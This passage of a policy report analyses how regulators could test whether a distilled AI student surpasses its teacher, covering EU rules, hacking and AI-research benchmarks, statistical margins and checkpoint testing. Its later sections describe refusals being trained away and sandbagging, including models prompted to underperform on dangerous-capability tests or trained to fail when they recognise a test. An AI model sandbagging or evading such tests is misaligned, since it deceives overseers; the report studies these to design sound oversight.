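The same work gives a reason to doubt that developers can easily limit one dangerous ability while improving a model's other abilities. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology-related data in gpt-oss's early training. The researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had received the full amount, and found that the two had similar biology scores. Halving the data is a mild measure, and a stricter filter might work better. But a student that learns general science from its teacher may also pick up dangerous biology.

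### The EU's reference-model rule

The closest existing rule to a test of whether a student has surpassed its teacher is Appendix 2 of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies may sign the Code to help show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues).

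Appendix 2 exempts a developer from some duties, such as arranging tests by independent evaluators, if its model is no more dangerous than an earlier model, which the Code calls a safe reference model. A distilled student that fails the comparison is still legal, but its developer has to do the full safety assessment.

#### Which teachers can be the reference

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a reference model has to meet three conditions.

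- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with acceptable results and a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There is no other good reason to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The requirement to know the reference model will probably matter most for distillation. The Code presumes that developers know enough about their own models, but it presumes this about another company's model only if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters. A company that distils its own teacher can therefore use that teacher as the reference, but a company that buys answers from a rival's closed model probably can't, even if its student is much weaker than the rival's model.

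The date condition is easier to meet. Phi-4's teacher, GPT-4o, was on the market before July 2025, so it would qualify without any new assessment.

#### What the student has to show

None of the student's scores on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks may exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin of error. This reverses the burden in the any-win test, since a student that clearly wins on one benchmark no longer qualifies automatically. The benchmarks must cover general capabilities as well as those specific to the risk. If the teacher in the worked pair were the reference, the student's leads in maths, science and hacking would all count against it.

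The Code makes an exception for minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. How the exception applies depends on the risk, because the Code treats each of its four specified risks separately: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. A 6-point lead in maths probably makes little difference to manipulation, so the student might still count as similarly safe for that risk. If the student solves a fifth more hacking problems than its teacher, that increase would be harder to dismiss as minor for cyber attacks. The Code gives no figure for "minor", so developers and the AI Office could disagree about what qualifies.

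Lightweight benchmarks are cheap to run, but they could miss a lead that appears only on long tasks with a large token budget.

The developer must also not foresee any materially different way in which the student could cause harm. This condition covers some dangers that scores don't measure. Suppose a student has the same scores as its teacher, but the teacher runs only on its owner's monitored servers, while anyone can download the student. An attacker could use the student without being monitored. The Code lists how a company distributes a model as a possible source of risk, so a downloadable student could fail this condition without surpassing its teacher at anything.

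A separate condition is that no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially. If a developer knows that its student is more willing to deceive users than the teacher was, it can't use good benchmark scores to dismiss that difference.

The European Commission also requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in what the developer knows about the reference model. The less a developer knows about the teacher, the further below it the student should score. The allowance for negligible error has the opposite effect, because it lets the student score slightly above the teacher. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or the allowance.

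A reference model can lose its status, for example if someone discovers that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. The student's developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete all the work it skipped. One discovery about a popular teacher could affect dozens of students at once.

This comparison would not apply to many distilled students, because the chapter covers only the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Training the 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier example took about a fourteenth of that, even including the compute used to generate its teacher's traces.

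#### "Match or exceed" in Article 3(64)

The AI Act instead compares a model with the most advanced general-purpose models of the day, whichever model taught it. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of those models, so a student that only matches them meets the definition.

A student that beats a weak teacher has surpassed it but probably doesn't have high-impact capabilities. A student that exactly matches a teacher among the world's best models does have those capabilities, even though it hasn't surpassed its teacher. Article 3(64) is more useful than a comparison with the teacher for a regulator worried about copies of the best models. It is much less useful for a regulator worried about a chain of students that each improve on their teacher but start well behind the best models.

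The bar also rises whenever someone releases a better model, so a student could stop matching the most advanced models without becoming any less able to cause harm. This can happen within months. Open-weight models now match the hacking performance that the leading models had about four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In 2025, AISI estimated the delay at 6 to 10 months. Nobody has shown that these open models are all distilled students, but the same problem would apply to a student at that level.

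Lower prices make old levels of ability more dangerous. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Lambert describes as distilled from several specialists. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. An absolute danger threshold would still apply to a cheap model after frontier models had become more capable.

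### Models beyond the danger line

OpenAI's policy has a higher danger level called "Critical". According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, a model reaches this level in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, was the first model to reach it.

AISI reported evidence for that rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that, unlike AISI's earlier networks, has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The models had to break in without human help.

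| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI switched off the hacking safeguards, so the results measure the models' ability rather than what the public can get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error provided a head start. AISI concluded that the results support the "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

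These are successive models, not a known student and teacher, but they illustrate a problem with a relative test. If GPT-6.2 Astra were the student and GPT-6 Astra the teacher, both would have a 100% success rate, so the student would not have surpassed its teacher, even though it needed only 36% of the time and 39% of the money. With so few runs, the tie could also hide a real difference, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. Once both models solve everything, the tester needs to use a harder network or compare time and cost as well.

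A different problem with an absolute test is that the verdict can depend on the choice of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra would fall short of the regulator's danger line if the line were set at solving an Elite challenge, but would be well past it if the line were set at breaking into a network like Zero Energy. The relative comparison depends less on where the line is set, since GPT-6 Astra beats the older model at every level where either of them solves anything. But even within hacking, the size of the lead depends on the mix of challenges, because GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 4.5 times as high as the older model's on the Easy challenges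 and only twice as high on the Medium ones.

### Ability at AI research

For a rule against self-improvement, the most relevant dangerous capability is AI research. A regulator could test a model's ability to do this research directly, instead of weighting maths, coding and science scores by how much they probably help with it.

Companies and regulators already treat the ability to automate AI research as dangerous. Under its policy, OpenAI tracks self-improvement alongside biology and hacking, and the European Commission lists the automation of AI research among the possible sources of severe risk. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.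 Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A regulator could use either milestone as an absolute threshold, but would first have to specify the tasks and how often a model must succeed at them.

#### Uneven success within research

A single score for AI research can hide as much as a single score for general ability. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human intervention. For August to mid-October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

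Suppose a teacher scored 79% at monitoring and 25% at writing serving code, while its student scored 84% and 21%. The student would have the higher average, by 52.5% to 52%. But if a project needed one task of each kind, and success on one didn't affect the other, the teacher would complete about 20% of projects (0.79 × 0.25) and the student about 18% (0.84 × 0.21). Whether the student has surpassed its teacher therefore depends on whether the regulator averages the task scores or counts finished projects.

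Counting finished projects seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because a strength at one stage of research can't always make up for a failure at another. But that depends on how people use the models. If researchers give each model only the tasks it does well and do the rest themselves, the student's lead in monitoring could speed up their work.

Records of everyday use are also a poor basis for a legal test. The estimated success rate of agents used by OpenAI's researchers rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the figures don't show how much the agents' ability changed. A legal test would need to give the student and its teacher the same fixed tasks.

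#### Choosing good experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used fixed tasks to measure experimental taste, their term for the part of research ability that involves choosing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. To separate this from programming skill, they had the model under test describe each experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The model under test could then plan the next experiment.

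The benchmark has eight tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and took the best human attempt as the baseline. They scored each model by how much less computation it needed than the expert. If $h_E(y)$ and $h_M(y)$ are the hours that the expert and the model need to reach a score of $y$, the compute multiplier is

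$$\frac{h_E(y)}{h_M(y)}$$

Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so $y$ is the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37.

Since the whole range is above 1, Opus 5.5 has passed an absolute line set at the level of the best expert attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 has not clearly done so. On the seven tasks that neither model refused, its multiplier was 1.68, with a range from 0.76 to 3.81. The ranges are very wide, even though each model attempted each task six times. Showing that a student has a modest lead over its teacher might take many more tasks, though comparing the two directly on the same tasks would probably be more precise than comparing each with an expert.

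The result can also depend on whether the regulator cares about speed or final quality. Jaffe and Sherburn measured both. They found that the compute multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while the models' final scores relative to the expert had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The student could even win on one measure and lose on the other. Suppose that on one task, a student reaches its teacher's final score in 10 hours instead of 40, then finishes only 5% higher. On another, it finishes with half of its teacher's final score, a level the teacher had reached after 25 hours.

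| | First task | Second task | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's compute multiplier | 4 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| Student's final score, as a multiple of the teacher's | 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

The student has surpassed its teacher in speed but not in final quality. Speed may matter more in a self-improvement loop, because halving the computation needed per discovery has the same effect as doubling the speed of a company's chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better experimental taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that the trend will continue and that eight small, quickly checked tasks represent research at the leading companies. A model that quickly finds mediocre answers might contribute little to problems that need much better ones.

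Measuring research taste separately from programming makes the benchmark more informative, but a regulator would need both measurements. A distilled student might learn to write excellent research code without learning which experiments are worth running. Its research ability would then depend on a person or a stronger model choosing its experiments.

A student can also contribute to the next model without doing any research, by producing good training data for it. Datology AI's rewriting experiment suggested that this can be a separate skill, so a student could be better at it than its teacher but worse at designing experiments. A research test wouldn't measure this, so the regulator might also train one copy of a small model on the student's outputs and another on the teacher's, then compare the results.

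### Students that lose their teacher's refusals

Distillation can produce a student that keeps the teacher's dangerous ability but refuses far fewer requests to use it. This could happen when the developer uses a common filter that keeps only the teacher's correct answers. The filter removes every refusal, because a refusal never solves the problem, so the student trains on thousands of examples of helping and none of refusing. How much this matters probably depends on how often the student refused before distillation.

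Wallace and colleagues showed that a model can lose its refusals without losing its ability, though they used deliberate fine-tuning, not distillation. Mild tuning reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to almost zero, while its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA held up. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fully fine-tuned version beat the human experts. Some of that gain came from improved ability in biology, but a tester who left the released model's refusals in place would have mistaken all of it for new ability.

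Turning safeguards off for both models avoids this mistake when measuring ability, but it also hides the loss of safeguards. Suppose a teacher and student would both solve 25% of the hacking problems if they never refused. The teacher refuses 90% of harmful requests and the student refuses 10%. If each model refuses easy and hard requests equally often, a casual attacker who makes a single request gets working help from the teacher 2.5% of the time and from the student 22.5% of the time. The student is nine times as likely to provide working help, even though it hasn't surpassed its teacher at hacking.

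A more capable model can also be less useful to such a person than a weaker one. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its hacking safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures, combined with the models' success rates on Irregular's Hard challenges, suggest that one such request would lead to a successful attack about 3% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only a rough illustration, because the figures come from different tests and a determined attacker would try many times.

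A regulator should therefore record ability and refusals separately. Multiplying them into one danger score would let a developer offset a large gain in hacking ability by adding refusals that someone might later remove. Under the EU's rule, which treats the two separately, a student that scores no higher than its teacher can still fail because of a known difference in safeguards.

How much the refusals should count depends on who controls the student's weights. If the developer keeps them private and can monitor how people use the student, a high refusal rate offers real protection, and losing that protection is a good reason to restrict the student even if its abilities haven't grown. If anyone can download the weights, attackers can train the refusals away, so the regulator should assume they will and compare the student's full ability with the danger line.

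## Setting the margin, the baseline and the time of the test

Each of these tests produces a measurement, such as a 5-point lead in hacking. To decide whether the student has surpassed its teacher, the rule must state how large a lead it allows, who has the burden of proof, which earlier model is the baseline and when the test takes place. Developers will know the rule in advance and may design their students with it in mind.

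### The burden of proof

Suppose the rule allows a margin of 2 percentage points in maths, so a student has surpassed its teacher only if its true lead is larger. A test gives a range of plausible values for the true lead. If the range includes 2 points, the test is inconclusive, and the verdict depends on whether the regulator must prove that the student has surpassed its teacher or the developer must prove that it hasn't.

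Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem. In a superiority trial, a company tries to show that its drug is better than the existing one, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie above zero. In a non-inferiority trial, it tries to show that its drug is not worse by more than a set margin. The same data can fail both tests. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives an example in which two drugs seem equally good, but the interval is so wide that the new one could still be unacceptably worse.

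Distillation reverses the direction, because the developer must show that its student is not *better* by more than the margin. The table assumes that exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of the questions.

| Questions | Student's measured lead | Plausible range (95%) | Verdict if the regulator must prove it | Verdict if the developer must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 6 points | −2 to 14 | Permitted | Forbidden |
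| 500 | 0 points | −4 to 4 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5,000 | 0 points | −1 to 1 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 5,000 | 6 points | 5 to 7 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In the second row, the student has the same score as its teacher but fails if the developer has the burden of proof. Putting the burden on the developer leads the regulator to block more harmless copies, while putting it on the regulator lets through more students that are better than their teachers. For a rule against self-improvement, letting a better student through is probably the worse mistake, because that student can go on to teach another model, while a developer whose harmless copy is blocked can pay for a larger test.

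The larger test could be expensive, because if a student is truly equal to its teacher, the developer needs about 3,900 questions to have an 80% chance of proving that the lead is below 2 points. The test needs fewer questions when the student is a close copy of its teacher. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found that models compressed to run more cheaply typically disagreed with their originals on 14% of questions in MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. At that rate, and with a slightly looser error threshold, a test would need 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin and four times as many for a 1-point margin. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had set a numerical margin in advance.

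A badly designed test helps the developer, whoever has the burden of proof. Suppose a tester takes the 500-question maths test, on which the student leads by 6 points, and adds 500 questions that both models always get right. The lead falls to 3 points, and its range changes from 2.1–9.9 points to 1–5 points. The first range was enough to show that the student had exceeded the margin, but the second isn't. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that regulation based on benchmarks has this weakness when models have nearly mastered those benchmarks.

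Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. According to the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the best scientific design adds a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial can't show much about the new one. Someone comparing a student model with its teacher could similarly include a third model already known to be somewhat better than the teacher, and discard the test if it doesn't detect that difference.

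#### How large a margin

Drug regulators often derive the margin from the harm they want to prevent. In the FDA's example of a new heart attack treatment, earlier trials indicated that the existing drug reduced the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points. The FDA decided that a new drug could lose at most half of that benefit, which gave a margin of 1.05 points. An AI regulator could start with the total gain in ability that would be dangerous, then allow each student a small fraction of it.

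A margin based on what the test can measure may be too large. If a lead of 1 point would be dangerous and the test can detect only leads of 2 points or more, the regulator needs a better test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for making automated decisions, uses a margin of 2 points and notes that this is the smallest its comparisons could show. The European Medicines Agency advises against choosing a margin because it is achievable, and strongly discourages changing the margin after seeing the results.

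### Drift over generations

A small margin can add up to a large gain if every student becomes the next teacher. If the first teacher has an ability of $C_0$ and each student may exceed its own teacher by $m$, the model after $n$ generations may reach

$$C_n = C_0 + nm$$

On Epoch AI's index, ten generations with a 2-point margin could add 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

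The margin also doesn't limit how fast the chain improves. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the index since September 2024. A chain that gained 2 points per generation would match that pace with seven generations a year, and would gain 24 points a year with a new student every month. The rule would allow such gains, but it's uncertain whether distillation could sustain them.

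Medicine has the opposite problem, called bio-creep. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about coronary stents and heart valves when each generation is tested only against the one before.

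The usual remedy is to keep an older baseline. The table shows where different baselines would stop a chain that starts at 130 and gains 2 points per generation.

| Baseline | Highest score allowed | Last generation permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate teacher, with a 2-point margin | No fixed limit | None |
| Original teacher, with a 2-point margin | 132 | 1st |
| Cumulative allowance of 6 points | 136 | 3rd |
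| Best model available on 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 12th |

#### A fixed original teacher

Comparing every student with the first teacher in its chain stops the drift, but the baseline becomes obsolete. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2 on the index, so under this rule its descendants could never exceed 128.2. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, already scores 142.4, so the rule would forbid students far weaker than it. Developers would respond by starting a new chain from a stronger teacher, which would reset the limit.

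An obsolete baseline is also hard to test. Questions that challenge a current student may be too hard for the old model to solve any, while the old model's benchmarks may be too easy for the student. The FDA warns that old results remain useful only if conditions have not changed in ways that matter, which it calls the constancy assumption. AI regulators have an advantage because they can rerun an old model if someone has kept its weights. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids bio-creep by comparing several lengths of treatment in the same trial, and a tester could likewise give every model in a chain the same new questions.

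#### A cumulative allowance

A cumulative allowance gives the whole chain a limited amount of improvement. If the regulator adds up all the gains and losses, everything in between cancels out:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i - C_{i-1}) = C_n - C_0$$

The allowance is then equivalent to keeping the original teacher as the baseline and using a larger margin. Counting gains without subtracting losses would make it stricter. A chain that went up 2 points, down 2 and up 2 again would use 4 points of its allowance, despite a net gain of only 2.

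The regulator could renew the allowance over time so that it doesn't become obsolete. An allowance of 4 points a year would limit the speed of improvement but still permit 20 points in five years. The regulator would also need reliable records of each model's ancestry, which may span several companies. Testers should compare the latest student directly with the first teacher rather than add up separate measurements. The sum of ten measurements, each with an independent standard error of 1 point, would have a standard error of about 3.2 points.

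#### A dated frontier

A dated frontier sets the limit at the ability of the best model available on a chosen day. On 1 January 2026, that was GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1. The same limit applies to every chain, so developers can't reset it by choosing another teacher, and regulators don't need to trace a model's ancestry.

The rule does less to limit improvement over a particular teacher, since a teacher at 130 could produce a student at 155 in a single step. The date also becomes obsolete if other training methods keep advancing. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 161.6, so the rule would have kept distilled students more than 6 points behind it. Moving the date forward automatically would solve that problem but could bring back the drift, because if the best models are themselves distilled, each one raises the limit for the next.

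The best compromise is probably to combine a dated frontier with a margin over the immediate teacher, and to move the date only by an explicit decision. The margin would limit each step, and the frontier would limit the whole chain. Students could still catch up with the best older models, but couldn't surpass them without the regulator's permission.

### When to test

A developer can't test whether a student has surpassed its teacher before the student exists. The regulator could rely on a forecast, test saved versions of the student during training, or restrict what the developer does with the finished model.

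*Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) offers one basis for a forecast. It divides problems into those on which the student does at least as well as its teacher and those on which the teacher does better. The student surpasses its teacher overall if its advantage on the first group outweighs its deficit on the second. Suppose the student leads by 10 points on 40% of the problems and trails by 5 points on the other 60%. Its overall lead is

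$$0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 5 = 1$$

If the deficit were 7 points instead of 5, the student would finish 0.2 points behind. The method also requires some training first, because it estimates the two groups from versions of the student and teacher already fine-tuned on the subject. Such a forecast could help a regulator choose which runs to watch, but it would be a weak basis for banning one.

#### Testing during training

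The verdict can depend on which checkpoint, or saved version of the student, is tested. In Zhong and colleagues' overshoot experiments, students passed their teachers and then fell back in 9 of 11 runs. On simulated science experiments, one Qwen student peaked at 44.4% and finished at 41.3%, while its teacher scored 42.4%. Those gaps are only a few of the 180 tasks, so they may be noise. The Gemma student's lead over its teacher on household tasks changed much more, from 13.9 points at its peak to 4.8 at the end. With a 5-point margin, the peak version would count as having surpassed its teacher, but the final version would not.

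The verdict should depend on the student's best checkpoint, because the developer can keep and use that version.

1. Before training, the developer registers the teacher, the student's starting model, the task list and the margin.
2. During training, the developer saves the student at agreed intervals and records a digital fingerprint of each version, so that nobody can swap one later.
3. An outside tester runs a short test on each checkpoint, and tests more often as the student approaches the limit.
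4. If a checkpoint seems to exceed the limit, training pauses while the tester repeats the comparison with new questions.
5. If the result holds, the developer must delete that version or place it under the regulator's control.

The repeat test matters because checking many versions, like comparing many tasks, makes a false alarm more likely.

The hardest part is choosing the interval between tests. The Qwen student solved only 52.1% of household tasks at update 11, far behind its teacher, but was clearly ahead when it peaked at update 15. Tests of long tasks can take many hours, and pausing training every few updates to run them might make it impractical. The tester could let training continue and test the saved versions later, but by then the better student would already exist.

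Different abilities can also peak at different times. The Gemma student did best on object-examination tasks at update 15, when it solved 74.2% of them. By the end of training, it solved only 28.0%, below its teacher's 46.2%. It did best on cleaning tasks at update 25 and on heating and cooling tasks at update 30. A developer who kept all three checkpoints could send each task to the one that handled it best, and the combination could surpass the teacher by more than any single checkpoint did.

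Checkpoint tests would also miss any training the developer didn't register. For example, a company could stop an approved run just below the limit and finish it in secret. Better prompts or tools could also raise the student's ability after its last test.

#### Limiting what happens next

Testing after training has finished is simpler, because the tester has one model and enough time to examine it. The regulator could then forbid the release of any student that had surpassed its teacher. But a company can use a student as the next teacher without releasing it, so a limit on release alone would not stop the self-improvement loop.

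The restriction should therefore also cover using the student to train other models or to do AI research. A developer could train and test the student, but would need approval before using it for either purpose. The test would then come before the student could help improve the next generation. The restriction still wouldn't prevent the student from existing, and the regulator would need access to the company's internal records to check how the student was being used.

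### Gaming the test

Most research on gaming concerns developers who want their models to look better than they are. Ho and colleagues looked for this in the data behind Epoch's index by comparing the abilities estimated from different sets of benchmarks. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimised for particular benchmarks or reported scores selectively. Under a ban on surpassing the teacher, the developer instead wants the student to score low and the teacher to score high.

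The easiest way to raise the teacher's score is to name a stronger teacher. A developer could train a student almost entirely on one model's answers, add a few from a much better model and ask the regulator to use the better one as the baseline. In self-distillation, giving the teacher a hint can also raise its score. *RELAY* (2026) describes a teacher that scores 90.5 with the marking criteria and a student that scores 40.4 without them. The student could double its score and still score below its nominal teacher. To prevent this, the rule could ignore teachers that supplied only a small share of the training data and also compare the student with its own starting model.

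Developers can also make a student look weaker. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) discusses sandbagging, in which a developer deliberately understates a model's ability, for example to avoid safety regulation. It cites an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their performance on harmless ones.

How easily this works depends on the test.

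| Test | An easy way for a better student to pass |
|---|---|
| Any-win | Leave out the tasks on which it wins |
| Majority | Split the tasks on which it loses into several |
| Dominance | Make it slightly worse at one task |
| Average | Make it much worse at one task that matters little in practice |
| Ability scale or effective compute | Choose benchmarks on which it does badly |
| Dangerous capability | Train it to fail when it recognises the test |

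Dominance is the easiest test to evade by weakening the student, while evading an average requires a larger loss of ability. With five equally weighted areas, a 20-point loss in factual recall would cancel out a 5-point gain in each of the other four. The any-win test is the hardest to evade this way, because the developer would have to remove every advantage the student had.

Developers can also evade the any-win test by mixing models. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) proved in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a regulator can use licences and fees to make breaking a rule unprofitable, without driving out developers who comply, only if mixing models that break the rule can never produce a service that complies with it. Suppose a teacher scores 72% in both maths and coding. One student scores 80% in maths and 60% in coding, and another scores 60% and 80%. Each beats the teacher in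 one subject, so both fail the any-win test. But if a developer sends each question to one of them at random, the combined service scores 70% in both subjects and passes. A test based on average scores can't be evaded this way, because a mixture of two students with higher averages than the teacher also has a higher average. A regulator using the any-win test can prevent the evasion by testing each underlying model separately.

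#### What secret questions would fix

Secret questions stop developers from training on the test. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, cites an earlier study in which researchers wrote a private version of a public arithmetic benchmark and found that some model families did up to 13% worse on it. *NitiBench+* divides its questions into a public set, a secret set and a reserve that will replace the secret set if it leaks. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the secret ones has probably trained on them. When testing whether a student has surpassed its teacher, the same check would reveal whether the developer had inflated the teacher's score.

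Keeping a test secret can have side effects. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI companies, users, funders and regulators. When benchmarks kept their questions and weights private, scores matched users' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks but less closely on a few. The paper treats the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast, but the results suggest that a regulator should publish which abilities the test covers and how much each one counts, and keep only the questions secret.

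*LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that secret questions need to be combined with other measures. It proposes that developers submit a frozen model, that all models run in the same standard software, and that the organisers publish the questions afterwards. Freezing the student and teacher would stop a developer from trying several versions and submitting the one whose result suits it best. Publishing the questions would let the developer challenge a mistaken verdict, which is especially important if the verdict has legal force.

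*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) goes further and recommends testing all models at the same time, then never using the questions again. This would suit a comparison between a student and its teacher, but it could be expensive, since five areas with 3,900 questions each would require 19,500 new questions for every test. A regulator could reduce the cost by testing many students together or drawing questions from a large secret pool and replacing part of it each time.

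None of these measures prevents deliberate weakness, because a student can fail secret questions as easily as public ones. They also don't help if the developer has persuaded the regulator to leave out an important task or use the wrong teacher. An outside team could look for hidden ability by briefly fine-tuning the student on practice questions in its weak areas and testing it again. If the student had really forgotten a set of facts, practice on different facts shouldn't bring them back, so a sudden recovery would suggest that it still had the ability.

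## Which distillation practices each definition would allow

The kinds of distillation a rule permits depend heavily on its test for whether a student has surpassed its teacher, because each kind tends to produce its own pattern of gains and losses.

### Seven practices

- Compressing a general model. The developer trains a small student to do most of what a large teacher can do at lower cost, a use that Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes as still everywhere. Li and Shi's student, which solved about half as many unfamiliar coding tasks as its teacher at a tenth of the cost, is an example.
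- Training a specialist. The student concentrates on one narrow task and may beat a much larger teacher at it. In *Distilling Visual Agents from Limited Interaction Experience* (2026), a student with 9 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 27 billion, and its success rate at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose by 23 points to 87.5%.
- Merging specialists. Several teachers each master one subject, and a single student learns from all of them. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, merged four teachers, each trained on a different logic puzzle, into one student that beat every teacher at its own puzzle.
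- Self-distillation at equal size. A model learns from its own answers. At Apple, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, raised the score of the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, from 42.4% to 55.3%.
- Distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The student learns from a teacher, then tries problems whose answers a program can check. According to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 by training three specialists, distilling their reasoning traces into one model and finishing with more reinforcement learning.
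- Teaching a stronger student with a weaker teacher. A developer can use an older, smaller model to speed up the training of its successor. Park and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, which ended up well ahead at maths.
- A chain of students. Each student produces training data for the next. In *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects essay from May 2026, Lambert describes a chain in which a GPT model writes data for a small specialist such as olmOCR, which turns PDFs into clean text, and the specialist's output then trains a new model.

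### The verdicts

The table shows the usual verdict for a well-trained student, assuming a broad list of tasks and no margin. The baseline is the student's immediate teacher, or the best single teacher if there are several. The last column uses the relative test, which forbids a student that is better than its teacher at hacking, weapons development or AI research.

| Practice | Any-win | Dominance | Average | Ability scale | Effective compute | Dangerous capability |
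|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing a general model | Depends | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training a specialist | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Depends |
| Merging specialists | Forbidden | Depends | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends |
| Self-distillation at equal size | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
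| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | Forbidden | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Weaker teacher, stronger student | Forbidden | Depends | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Chain of students | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |

The any-win test forbids six of the seven practices, while the dominance test doesn't reliably forbid any of them. It is unclear whether two of the tests would allow even ordinary compression. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on 2 of 13 benchmarks, which counts as surpassing it under the any-win test, and it also scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's ability scale.

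### Harmless and harmful specialists

Suppose a developer distils a student that translates Icelandic better than its teacher but is 20 points worse at everything else. The any-win test forbids this student, although the student could contribute almost nothing to building a better AI system. Requiring the student to win by a minimum margin before it is forbidden wouldn't help if its lead in translation were large.

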